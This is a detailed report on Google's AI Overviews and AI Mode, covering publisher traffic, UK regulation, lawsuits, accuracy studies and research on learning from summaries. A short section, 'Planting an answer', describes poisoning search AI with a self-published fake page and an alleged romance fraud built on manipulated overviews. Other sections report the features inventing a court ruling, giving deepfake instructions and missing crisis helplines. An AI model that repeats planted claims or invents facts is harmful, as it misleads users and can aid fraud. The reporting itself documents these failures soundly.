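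The switch covers a whole "property", Search Console's word for a registered site, and every property is included unless its owner opts out, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. A newspaper can't use one switch to protect its recipes and still have its breaking news cited. Many owners of small sites will probably never open the setting.

The CMA prompted Google to offer this. It proposed an opt-out in January, Google said in March that it was developing one, and the test began on the day the CMA made its order. The title of the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* suggests that rights holders cautiously welcomed the order.

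At first, publishers had to decide whether to opt out without knowing how many clicks they would lose. The reports Google introduced with the switch showed how often a site's links appeared in AI features, but not how often people clicked them. One site opted out and found that AI features had been sending it an estimated 21% of its Google clicks (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). Clicks on its regular listings may have risen afterward, which would have offset some of the loss. Other sites may get quite different results, but few publishers would risk a fifth of their Google visits to test this.

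Google added clicks to the reports on 1 December. It said half of the sites that appear daily in its AI features had a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*). The other half therefore did no better there. The comparison can't measure how many people read the AI answer and clicked on nothing when they would once have opened a page.

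In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) checked several sites and found that most did worse in AI features than in Search overall. Between the two periods he compared, links to every site appeared more often in AI features, but click-through rates fell for most. He warned that his sites weren't a fair sample.

Wilson-Beales advised publishers to add up their AI clicks before opting out, but to treat the total as traffic they might lose, since some of those readers might still arrive through ordinary results. He also passed on a report that opting out could remove a site from the Top Stories box when that box appears inside an AI Overview. Google hasn't confirmed this, but losing that placement might matter more to a news publisher than losing the citations.

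### Badges for trusted sites

Google's other main offer was to make some links stand out through Preferred Sources, which lets readers choose sites they like and puts a badge on links to them. On 27 May it extended the badges to AI Overviews and AI Mode and opened the feature to any site that publishes fresh material, according to PPC Land (2026). A site qualifies only if it has its own domain or subdomain, so a blog at example.com/blog can't be chosen separately from the rest of example.com. Publishers can ask readers to select them through a link or a button, which Google supplies in 16 languages.

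Google said readers had chosen more than 345,000 different sources and were twice as likely to click a link with the badge. The higher click rate doesn't show that the badge doubles a site's traffic, because people choose sites they already like and would probably click those links more often even without the badge.

The "Highly Cited" label marks articles that many other reports cite. Google introduced it in Top Stories in 2022 and in May extended it to more article links on the results page. Publishers don't apply for it. In principle, it helps the newspaper that did the reporting compete with sites that rewrote it. But PPC Land doubted that it would help new sites much, because larger outlets that pick up their stories may collect the citations instead.

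Barry Schwartz, who has covered Google for more than two decades, said he would rather have the Google traffic of five years ago than the preferred sources feature. The feature is for readers who already know a site, so it does little for small sites that depend on new readers finding them through search.

### What is Google paying?

In September, Digiday's *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) revealed that Google had been quietly testing an "AI contribution pilot", which pays publishers when their work contributes significantly to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Google decides what counts as significant. Publishers in the pilot see a monthly sum in Search Console, with no explanation of how Google calculated it. They can leave at any time.

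Google approached publishers with an offer to pay them for AI Overviews. The offer appealed more to small and medium-sized publishers than to large ones. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* estimated that about 100 were taking part. Google confirmed the test to Digiday but called it an early-stage pilot for learning how to reward good content.

Google's AI payments to publishers differ greatly in size. *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that one early participant was on course to receive more than $1 million a year, while another had received between $50,000 and $60,000. Several small and medium-sized publishers said their payments equaled roughly 0.1% of their advertising revenue.

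Suppose a site earns $1,000,000 a year from advertising, half of it from readers who come through Google. If the pilot paid 0.1% of that revenue, the site would receive $1,000. If AI Overviews cut its visits from Google by 19%, it would lose $95,000, and the payment would cover about 1% of the loss. The 19% figure is the average loss of clicks in the experiment that hid AI Overviews.

Critics told Digiday the scheme looked like "a legal fig leaf" that Google could show to regulators and judges. The small sums support that view, but the million-dollar participant is harder to reconcile with it. A company testing how to value contributions might well get odd results at first, and publishers can't judge the formula without seeing it. Abu-Fadel reported that sites on subjects with keen readers and little competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, tended to earn more. That would make sense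 if Google pays for material it can't easily get elsewhere.

Google has been clearer about what it won't pay for. Its head of public policy for copyright, Roxanne Carter, told the British parliament that the company doesn't believe it needs a licence to train on pages outside a paywall, Digiday reported. Carter argued that training is statistical analysis rather than copying. In a policy paper quoted by Press Gazette, Google said deals for "specialised, non-public" content were the most likely to last. A free recipe site has no non-public content to sell, so its best hope of payment is the pilot.

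### What can the CMA require?

A 2024 law lets the CMA set binding rules for companies with "strategic market status", meaning lasting power in a digital market. The CMA gave Google that status in general search in October 2025. Google can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) orders Google to let publishers withhold their pages from its AI, for both grounding and training. Google can't lower a site's ranking for using the control. Google must also attribute publishers' material clearly, give readers a way to reach it, and tell publishers how people engage with their work in AI features. Most of this took effect six months after the order, at the start of December 2026. Google released its click figures the same week, probably partly because of the deadline, although it gave them to sites worldwide.

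Google has until about March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages, which would allow a newspaper to withhold its recipes but not its news. Google had objected that page-level control would require constant re-crawling and confuse users, but the CMA saw no evidence of extra crawling.

The order doesn't require Google to remove what its models have already learned, and Google can still use withheld pages that turn up in open-source datasets, which many publishers called a loophole. The CMA also refused to require separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode because it thought they would make the controls too complicated. Some publishers wanted to leave AI Mode but felt they had to stay in AI Overviews because those are so prominent on the results page.

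Google's objections deserve some weight. It warned that the rules could "place Google under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals", and the order doesn't bind OpenAI. Google also feared that publishers would allow grounding, which can bring them visits, but refuse the training that makes AI answers possible.

The CMA put off dealing with payment to publishers. The Daily Mail's owner, DMG Media, and the consumer group Which? wanted it to speed up its work on fair terms. The CMA replied that it would watch whether publishers could get fair payment, and would act "if needed". It listed Google's May announcement among the changes it was monitoring.

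Britain's CMA imposed two more requirements on Google in June 2026. One covers fair ranking of businesses in search results, and the other lets people move their search data to other services, according to Telecompaper's *CMA imposes new fair ranking, data portability requirements on Google Search*. Another requirement, on users' choice of search engine, was still a proposal in late October, when the CMA published responses to its consultation.

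### The cases in Washington and Brussels

Penske's suit could bring a publisher money. Penske argues that Google abuses its power in search by requiring publishers to supply content for AI Overviews in return for being listed, which reduces Penske's visits and revenue. Google disputes this. If Penske wins, American antitrust law allows it three times its proven losses, and the court could order Google to stop making search listings depend on supplying AI Overviews. A victory would also encourage other publishers to sue. But Penske has to prove how much of its loss came from AI Overviews, and the traffic evidence makes that hard for any single company. In October 2026, Abu-Fadel described the case as still contested.

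The American government's search monopoly case has given publishers little direct help. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and in September 2025 he restricted its exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He declined to give publishers the AI opt-out that the government had asked for. The remedies may help rival search engines, but they don't give publishers payment or control over how Google uses their pages. PPC Land reported in late May 2026 that Google had formally appealed the monopoly ruling. If the appeal succeeds, publishers could lose any indirect benefit from increased competition.

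The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google breaks competition law by using publishers' content for AI without paying them fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse. The investigation could reach further than the British order because it covers compensation as well as consent. The Commission could also require changes across the European Union and fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The investigation has no legal deadline, and it was still open in October, according to Abu-Fadel.

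News reports sometimes confuse this investigation with a 2024 inquiry into how Google treats competing services in its results. The record fine that PPC Land said the Commission was preparing in May came from the 2024 inquiry. Any such fine would go to public funds, not to publishers.

### Why does one publisher's opt-out achieve so little?

An AI Overview reduces visits to every site on the results page, including those it doesn't use. If one of ten kettle-review sites opts out, Google can still write its answer from the other nine. Searchers still have less reason to click, and the site that opted out loses its link in the overview.

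To see how this traps publishers, suppose ten equally good sites compete for 1,000 searches. People click 620 times when Google shows no overview, roughly the rate in the experiment, and 370 times when it shows one. Suppose 30 of those 370 clicks go to links inside the overview. Google can write the overview as long as one site is willing to be used in it.

| Sites that opt out | Clicks for each site that stays in | Clicks for each site that opts out |
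|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | – |
| One | About 37 | 34 |
| Nine | 64 | 34 |
| All ten | – | 62 |

If all ten sites left, each would get 62 clicks, compared with 37 if they all stayed. But each site gets more clicks by staying, whatever the others do. Even if the other nine left, the tenth would get 64 clicks by staying, so all ten are likely to stay. They can't easily agree to leave together, because competition law often forbids rivals from organising a joint boycott.

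Publishers told the CMA that the prominence of AI Overviews might leave them unable to opt out in practice. Two respondents, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, pointed to the European Union's copyright directive, which gave press publishers a right to refuse use of their work or demand a fee. Davies and Cohen argued that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined that right, so they recommended compulsory licensing.

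The CMA still expected the opt-out to improve publishers' bargaining power, and for some it might. If only one newspaper covers a town's council, Google loses that original reporting when the newspaper opts out. But the opt-out covers only the newspaper's own pages, and anyone may repeat the facts on them. If other sites rewrite the story and don't opt out, Google can ground its answer in their versions.

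### Which remedies would bring back visits or income?

Publishers would recover the most visits if Google answered fewer questions itself. The CMA didn't propose this change, which would remove summaries that some people find useful.

Better links would recover only a little of the lost traffic. If guaranteed, prominent links doubled the 1% click rate that Pew found for links inside AI summaries, sites would get about 10 visits from every 100 searches with a summary instead of 9, compared with 15 from every 100 searches without one. Clear attribution would still help readers who want to check an answer.

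Many publishers, including the BBC and the Guardian's owner, asked the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for Search and AI. Sites could then block the AI crawler themselves and see in their own records what each crawler had collected. Supporters also thought this would make it easier to use outside marketplaces that sell AI companies access to sites. The CMA accepted that separate crawlers could be as effective as better controls, but thought they would cost much more, partly because Googlebot alone accounts for about half of all web crawling. Google could still pass pages from one system to the other internally, so somebody would have to check how it used them under either approach.

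The CMA was probably right that separate crawlers wouldn't add much protection by themselves. They would give publishers firmer control over consent and perhaps a better way to charge. But if one of ten kettle-review sites blocked the AI crawler, that site would still compete with an answer written from the other nine.

Payment is the only one of these remedies that could replace lost income without bringing readers back. It suits sites funded by advertising better than those that need visitors to become subscribers, because it doesn't bring in new readers. It also lets Google influence which journalism earns money, unless a regulator or an independent body sets the terms. At the rates most small publishers have described, the pilot wouldn't pay for a single reporter. A compulsory scheme could pay far more, and it would avoid the trap of the ten sites because Google would owe money to whichever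 site it used.

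## How often are the answers wrong, and who is responsible?

In the best-known test, AI Overviews got about one in ten factual questions wrong. That test ended three months before the May 2026 redesign, but tests from the weeks after the redesign found similar error rates. A German court has held Google directly responsible for false statements in two overviews, and Google said it would appeal.

### How an answer goes wrong

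To write an answer, Google's system has to find suitable pages, read them correctly and combine what they contain. It can fail at any step, and it can also link a sentence to a page that doesn't support it.

In spring 2026 The New York Times published several examples of wrong answers, in an article that also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* One error began with poor sources. AI Overviews gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook page with no opening date, a travel blog that was vague about the date, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

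In another case, the system misread a good source. The overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

AI Overviews can also combine facts that don't belong together. *Google Search*, a July 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, gives an example. Testers asked who was number one on the Billboard Artist 100, which ranks musicians. AI Overviews named the performer of the number one song, which comes from a different Billboard chart.

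An unsupported citation is harder to spot, because the sentence may be true and the linked site respectable. The system has usually consulted the linked page, according to Common Sense Media, but it blends and paraphrases several pages at once, so the resulting sentence may not match any of them.

### Where the one-in-ten figure comes from

The Times asked Oumi, a startup that makes tools for building and checking AI models, to measure how accurate the overviews were. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions that OpenAI wrote, each with a known answer. A program typed the questions into Google and saved each overview, along with the passages its links pointed to. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then judged whether the overview contained the right answer. One of Oumi's own models judged whether the passages supported each claim.

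Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when AI Overviews used Gemini 2 for the hardest questions, and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded AI Overviews to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose sources didn't fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. In February, only 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported.

The figures for support are less reliable than those for accuracy. Oumi compared each claim only with the passage that Google's link pointed to, and it acknowledged that Google's system might have used other parts of the page or sources it never listed. Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result, since its own product found the faults. People who checked the product's judgments found few mistakes, but one of their samples contained only 25 overviews.

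Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's own corrected version differ by no more than about three percentage points. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because three points would be a third of a 9% error rate.

Adriance's stronger point is about what people search for. Few people ask when Bob Marley's house became a museum, and a test of difficult questions probably overstates how often AI Overviews get easy ones wrong. The test also leaves out questions with no single short answer, such as what to do about a persistent cough, where a mistake could matter far more.

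*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) also arrived at roughly one in ten, but it measured whether sources supported claims. The study used 55,393 searches from March and April 2026 and found that the cited sources failed to support 11% of 98,020 claims. Most of those claims were missing from the source and could still be true. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, made the result widely known in November, when it was already half a year old. Oumi had found no support for about a third of claims, perhaps partly because it used harder questions and checked a passage rather than a whole page.

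### How many wrong answers is that?

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day. If 42% of them produced an overview, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people would see about 5.75 billion overviews a day. If 9% of those were wrong, that would be about 520 million wrong answers a day.

News reports gave very different totals for wrong answers, mainly because they assumed different shares of searches show an overview. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gave a total of up to 225 billion a year, which is consistent with an overview on half of all searches. TechSpot reported more than 57 million an hour, which requires an overview on every search and an error rate of 10%. The table keeps the error rate at 9% and changes only the share of searches with an overview.

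| Share of searches with an overview | Basis for the share | Wrong answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | About 170 million |
| 42% | Agarwal and Sen's participants | About 520 million |
| 50% | Implied by Chandler's total | About 620 million |
| 100% | Implied by TechSpot's total | About 1.2 billion |

All four totals come from applying an error rate for difficult questions to everything people search for. If the true rate were 2%, the 520 million would fall to about 115 million. Almost any error rate would produce an enormous total at Google's scale, so the rate per person is easier to judge. Someone who reads three overviews a day would get about two wrong answers a week at 9%, and fewer than two a month at 2%.

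### Did the answers improve after May?

Common Sense Media ran its tests from 19 May to 1 July 2026, just after Gemini 3.5 Flash became the default in AI Mode.

| Test | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on questions with known answers, such as who holds an office | 85–90% | 90–100% |
| Fully accurate on news from the previous few days | About 75% | About 75% |
| Rejected a false premise in the question | About 50% | About 80% |

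Questions with false premises produced the most striking errors. When testers asked about a Supreme Court ruling "last Thursday" on student data privacy, AI Overviews described a unanimous decision and named a defendant, although no such ruling existed. People often ask questions like this when they half-remember a news story.

The questions differ from Oumi's, so the results can't show whether accuracy rose or fell after the redesign, but they suggest that errors remained common. When testers repeated the same history questions, 43% of the responses differed in accuracy, depth or point of view. A teacher who tries a search before a lesson therefore can't know what the class will see. Google replaced the model behind AI Mode again in November, so these results are for an earlier version.

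Google told reporters in June that it invests heavily in AI Overviews so that the "vast majority" of answers are accurate. Nine accurate answers in ten would fit that description. Google can also point to the improvement Oumi measured, and to the benefit of looking things up before answering. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked on its own, and Google said AI Overviews did better.

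### Are the ordinary links more reliable?

Web pages contain mistakes too, and an overview may draw on better pages than a searcher would have opened. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the sites cited in overviews were more credible than those on the first page of results. But of the more than 2,100 citations Common Sense Media reviewed, 29% led to sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, and only 30% to high-quality sources such as universities and government agencies. Both findings could be right, since ordinary results also include many Reddit threads.

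Neither Oumi nor Common Sense Media tested how often people reach the right answer using the links alone, the comparison that would settle the matter. The Times described one case in which the links helped. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. In its overview, Google answered that there were no credible reports of his death. A Daily Mail headline just below it mentioned the mystery surrounding his death. Punwasi noticed the contradiction because both were on the page, and a single written answer could easily have hidden it.

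### Planting an answer

Some wrong answers come from deliberate manipulation. Before the redesign, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published a post titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website and put himself first in an invented South Dakota championship. A day later, Google listed him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists and cited his victory. He confirmed in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had also fooled ChatGPT.

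Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that almost nobody searches for this subject, which made it easy for one page to dominate. A system that finds a single relevant page has nothing to compare it with. An ordinary search might also have ranked Germain's post first, but readers would have seen that Germain himself had published the results naming him champion.

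Google said its AI features use the same protections that keep most spam out of its results, and that most of these examples were "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". The hot dog searches fit that description, but people often search for someone they have just met, and there may be very little about that person online.

The FBI has described one such case, in which an Oregon man and a partner allegedly defrauded dozens of women of $1.3 million. Manipulated AI Overviews allegedly helped convince victims that he was a professional American football player, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (2026). If the allegations are true, the sensible precaution of looking someone up could help a fraudster.

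### Tests on children's accounts

Common Sense Media gave AI Overviews and AI Mode its worst rating, "Unacceptable" risk, for children and teenagers. Its researchers set up accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old, left Google's SafeSearch filter on, and ran 2,624 tests on subjects from homework to mental health.

For each feature, they identified 214 prompts that described a clear crisis or dangerous behaviour, where the response should have included a helpline or advice to get medical help. AI Overviews included this 58% of the time and AI Mode 77%, below the organisation's minimum of 95%. AI Mode reached 96% on suicidal thoughts, while AI Overviews missed 29% of even the explicit statements. Both features sometimes recommended an eating-disorder helpline that had closed in 2023.

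AI Mode also completed all 180 homework assignments the researchers gave it. Both features gave instructions for making deepfakes, convincing fake images or recordings of real people. Both features responded well when testers expressed romantic feelings for the AI, making clear that it was not a person and suggesting human company to those who said they were lonely.

A severe harm that occurs often enough earns a product the lowest grade, "Unacceptable," however well it does elsewhere, so the rating doesn't mean that most answers are dangerous. Nor is 58% an estimate of how real children's searches turn out, because the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. But both features belong to Google and faced the same kinds of prompts, and the gap between them suggests that Google could make AI Overviews safer with technology it already has.

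Google disputed the report on the day it came out, according to *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026). It also told Common Sense Media that it had made changes in response to some of the prompts. Common Sense Media had not checked those changes before publishing. Parents can block the separate Gemini app, but they can't switch off the AI features in Search.

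### Whose words are they?

In January 2026, searches for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced overviews that began by confirming the suspicion. According to the overviews, the publisher and a subsidiary lured customers into subscription traps and changed names to avoid identification. According to one, the publisher also billed people after phone calls that never took place. The system had confused the two companies with other businesses and cited a law firm's warning that mentioned neither.

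The companies complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and directed them to an online form. On 10 February a search still produced similar text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted a temporary injunction (case 26 O 869/26) ordering Google to stop making the false claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The overviews had changed by then, but the judges saw no guarantee that the system wouldn't repeat the claims.

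Google argued that the rule for lists of links should also cover AI Overviews, because they too just display other people's information. Under that rule, Google has to act on a link only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned in 2018 that a search engine can't reasonably check every page before listing it, and that people could hardly use the internet without search engines.

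The Munich judges disagreed, because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that were in none of the linked pages.

| | List of links | AI Overview, according to the Munich court |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the statement? | The linked website | Google |
| Can Google check it? | Not easily, since it usually has no contact with the site | Yes, by comparing the overview with its sources |
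| When must Google act? | After notice of an obvious violation | Possibly only after notice, but even if the violation isn't obvious |
| Do people need the service to use the web? | Yes | No, because the links still work without it |

The judges also worried that victims would have nobody to hold responsible. The publishers couldn't sue a website if none had made the false claim, and the old rule would have protected Google unless the falsehood was obvious.

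Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which can make a publisher liable even if the article inside corrects the impression it gives. It added that an overview would be of little use if people had to check every link. On this view, Google remains responsible whether or not users check.

The court sided with Google on one claim, that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency. It refused to ban the claim because the publishers hadn't shown it was false, and it wasn't damaging enough for Google to have to prove it true.

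Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but does not say the same of the theory of liability. Other courts may reject that theory. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that a Berlin court dismissed trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI summaries four days after the Munich judgment. The Berlin court reasoned that users understand the summaries as coming from other websites. Both results could stand because the cases involved different areas of law, but the courts took opposite views of how readers understand a summary.

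Google said it would appeal against the Munich ruling (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). No decision on the appeal had become public by early December. Techdirt suggested that Google could withdraw AI Overviews from Germany if it lost. Checking an overview against its sources whenever someone complains would cost less, and the court did not rule out that this would be enough.

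American courts have not yet settled who is responsible for wrong AI answers. In July a Delaware judge allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a defamation suit over false accusations generated by Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She did not decide whether Google was liable, and the case does not concern AI Overviews.

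Even if higher courts uphold the Munich ruling, it will apply to few of the errors that Oumi counted, because it only protects people and companies from false statements that damage their reputations. A wrong opening date for the Bob Marley Museum damages nobody's reputation, so readers have to catch that kind of error themselves.

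## Do AI answers replace people's own judgement of sources?

AI answers do part of the work of judging sources, and in experiments most people accepted the answers without checking them. It is less clear whether people lose a skill this way, because many did little checking when Google showed only links, and the experiments have been too short to tell whether anyone gets worse at judging sources.

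The critics who raised this in May 2026 worried more about readers than publishers. Readers given a list of links have to decide whom to believe. An answer engine makes much of that decision for them, and they can't easily find out how. Computing wrote that the redesign was "damaging the critical abilities of users", but offered no evidence.

### Choice, secrecy and learning

In WNYC's *Ask AI or just Google it?*, an NPR report from the week of the announcement, independent technology analyst Carolina Milanesi said, when discussing shopping, that an ordinary search left her feeling "in control as to which answer I take". Even if an AI's answers are all accurate, someone who tells it to find a pair of Jordans can't be sure whether it looked for the best offer or used a shop that had paid to be included.

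Google has a commercial interest in these conversations. Elizabeth Reid told NPR that people who write in natural language reveal when they have moved from researching to buying, so Google can show them better ads.

Sarah T. Roberts, who directs the Center for Critical Internet Inquiry at the University of California, Los Angeles, told NPR that Google's ranking had long been "by design, inscrutable to end users", and that AI would make it even harder to understand.

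Thomas Germain, the BBC journalist who ran the hot dog experiment, told On Point that working out where information came from used to be a huge part of looking things up. He said Google still provides links, but they are "small and buried", and the page's design discourages people from clicking them.

The presenter, Meghna Chakrabarti, asked AI Mode on air whether the Supreme Court's rulings on the Voting Rights Act were good or bad for American democracy, and got a few basic arguments on each side. The arguments that the rulings hurt democracy had only one link beside them, to an Instagram page, though a separate list on the right of the screen included The Washington Post and the National Constitution Center. Germain conceded that for many searches an answer may serve people better than "some random webpage".

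Tina Grotzer, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, said on the same programme that people build lasting understanding through effort, and that they need to see how their question connects to related ones. Chakrabarti worried that AI Mode's suggested follow-up questions would shape what people think of asking next. Grotzer's argument applies to people who want to understand a subject, and much less to those looking up a simple fact, such as when the chemist closes.

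### What does judging a source involve?

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) points out that a list of links lets readers see whether sources agree and who published each one. An AI answer takes over some of the steps in judging sources and makes others harder.

| Step | With a list of links | With an AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible sources | Google ranks them, and the reader chooses which to open | Google chooses which to use |
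| Comparing them | The reader skims the list or opens several pages | The system does it, and the reader sees only the result |
| Checking who wrote them | The reader sees a site's name with every result | The reader still has to do it, with less prominent names |
| Reconciling conflicts | The reader decides whom to believe | The system often decides, and may not mention the conflict |

Suppose a food-safety agency says cooked rice keeps for one month in the freezer, and a recipe blog says six. A reader who sees both figures under the links may notice the conflict and side with the agency. A summary might merge them into "one to six months", a range neither source gave, and the reader would not know there was anything to decide. Gonzales described this as compressing uncertainty along with information. A better summary would attribute each figure to its source, and AI Mode did at least tell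 Chakrabarti that people disagreed.

Checking a claim from a summary can also take more work than choosing a good source to begin with. The reader has to open the linked pages and look for the sentence that supports the claim, and sometimes there isn't one.

Full questions bring up AI Overviews more often than keywords do, so *Measuring Google AI Overviews* suggests that less experienced searchers may see more of them. If so, the people with the least practice at judging sources would get the fewest chances to improve.

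### Do people learn less from a summary?

The largest set of experiments on this supports Grotzer. Shiri Melumad of the University of Pennsylvania and Jin Ho Yun of New Mexico State University (NMSU) ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants in all. They published the results in PNAS Nexus in October 2025 as *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. Yun told NMSU's news office that ordinary search makes people "pose queries, compare sources and synthesize", and that language models replace this work with one summary. He and Melumad expected people who skipped these steps to end up with shallower knowledge.

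In the first experiment described in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. Some researched the topic with Google and others with ChatGPT, and then they all wrote their advice.

ChatGPT might have given people worse information than Google did. The second experiment, with 1,979 people, controlled for this by giving everyone the same results, either as a series of linked websites or as a single summary. The third compared Google's ordinary search with its AI Overviews, this time for advice on living more healthily.

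Across the experiments, people who learned from summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and less original. Participants still reported shallower knowledge when the summaries included live web links.

Price (2025), in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search*, reports an experiment in which 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had researched it. They found the advice based on AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

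These results are consistent, and the experiment with identical facts makes it hard to attribute the differences to ChatGPT's content. But the paper's abstract gives the direction of the differences, not their size, so the loss of depth from reading a summary could be small or large. The participants' pay also didn't depend on how good their advice was, which gave them little reason to read beyond the summary. Hedrih notes that the effect held in later experiments on topics that mattered to the participants personally.

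Someone who writes less advice may still know enough to plant a garden. In *Learning and Engaging With AI*, Marois et al. (2026) directly tested what participants remembered after researching a subject on the web, with or without help from a chatbot. The two groups differed in mental workload and in how they searched, but remembered about the same amount. Marois et al. concluded that how people interact with a tool affects their learning more than the tool does.

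Both findings could be right. Two people can remember the same facts about tomatoes and frost even if only the one who compared several gardening sites has thought about how those facts fit together. A memory test could easily miss that thinking, which is the part of learning Grotzer cares about most.

### What happens when the answer is wrong?

People who use an AI tool tend to repeat its mistakes. The clearest demonstration is an experiment that Spatharioti and her colleagues at Microsoft Research ran in spring 2023 and first reported in a preprint, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023).

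The researchers asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service and to choose a car from each of five pairs. The right choice was the car with more cargo space for its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. The researchers picked the fifth pair because the tool often got it wrong. For one large car, it tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task required the figure with them folded down.

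| Result | Ordinary search | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per decision | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average number of searches per decision | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choice on the four routine pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice on the fifth pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The difference on the routine pairs could have been due to chance. On the fifth pair, people with the AI tool did about as well as the tool did. Of the 51 people who had it, 30 asked just one question about that pair. The tool gave 23 of those 30 a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong car. Nobody who got a wrong figure looked it up again, although the figure was strangely small for such a big car. Afterwards, the AI tool's users rated it as reliable as the search engine's users rated theirs.

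Whether the time saved is worth the extra mistakes depends on what someone is choosing. If they make 100 such choices and 10 of them resemble the fifth pair, the AI tool would save about three hours and cause about five extra mistakes. That might be fine for light bulbs, but few people would accept it for medicines.

A second experiment, with 120 people and an older model, tested a warning that highlighted figures in red when the model had assigned them a low probability. On the difficult choice, 53% of people who saw the red warnings got the right answer, compared with 26% of those who saw no highlighting. A version that also marked the more probable figures in green did about as well, at 58%.

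The warning highlights worked mainly because they prompted people to search again. Without highlighting, 19 people began the difficult choice by asking about the whole comparison at once. All 19 got a wrong answer, and only two asked a useful follow-up. With highlighting, 15 out of 31 did. These people could still check an answer, but they needed a reason to doubt it first.

This weakens Google's argument to the Munich court that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. Pichai gave similar advice in November 2025, telling the BBC that people shouldn't "blindly trust" what AI tools tell them. The people choosing cars could check too, but hardly any did until the tool pointed to a particular number. Google could mark doubtful claims in the same way, but Spatharioti and colleagues caution that it is technically hard to make confidence signals match how often a model is right.

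### Do links make people check?

Google's answers come with links, which the tool in the car experiment lacked. The links help people who open them, but few do. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several AI systems in which ChatGPT's references were used the most. Even so, people clicked on them only about 12% of the time and hovered over them, which can bring up a preview, about 22% of the time. Satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate, such as the Chinese model Qwen.

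Links may even make people less cautious. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), by Sinan Aral, Haiwen Li and Rui Zuo, cites a large experiment in which people trusted AI answers more when they came with references, even if the references were wrong or invented. Perhaps readers take a link as a sign that somebody has checked the answer.

Larger links would therefore only partly address Germain's complaint about small ones. They would help readers who already want to check, but might also reassure people who never click.

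### Do tests of chatbots apply to Google?

Unlike the tools in most of these experiments, a Google results page still shows a list of links under the AI Overview. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, more than a quarter of searches with an overview led to a click on an outside website. Even someone who doesn't click may see a headline that contradicts the summary, as the man who looked up Hulk Hogan did. AI Overviews therefore probably replace people's judgement less than the chatbot experiments suggest.

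They apply better to AI Mode, which works much more like ChatGPT, and so to anyone who types a follow-up question under an overview.

Google's models also make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 did in 2023. People therefore see fewer wrong answers, but that doesn't make them better at spotting the ones that remain. They might check less as mistakes become rarer.

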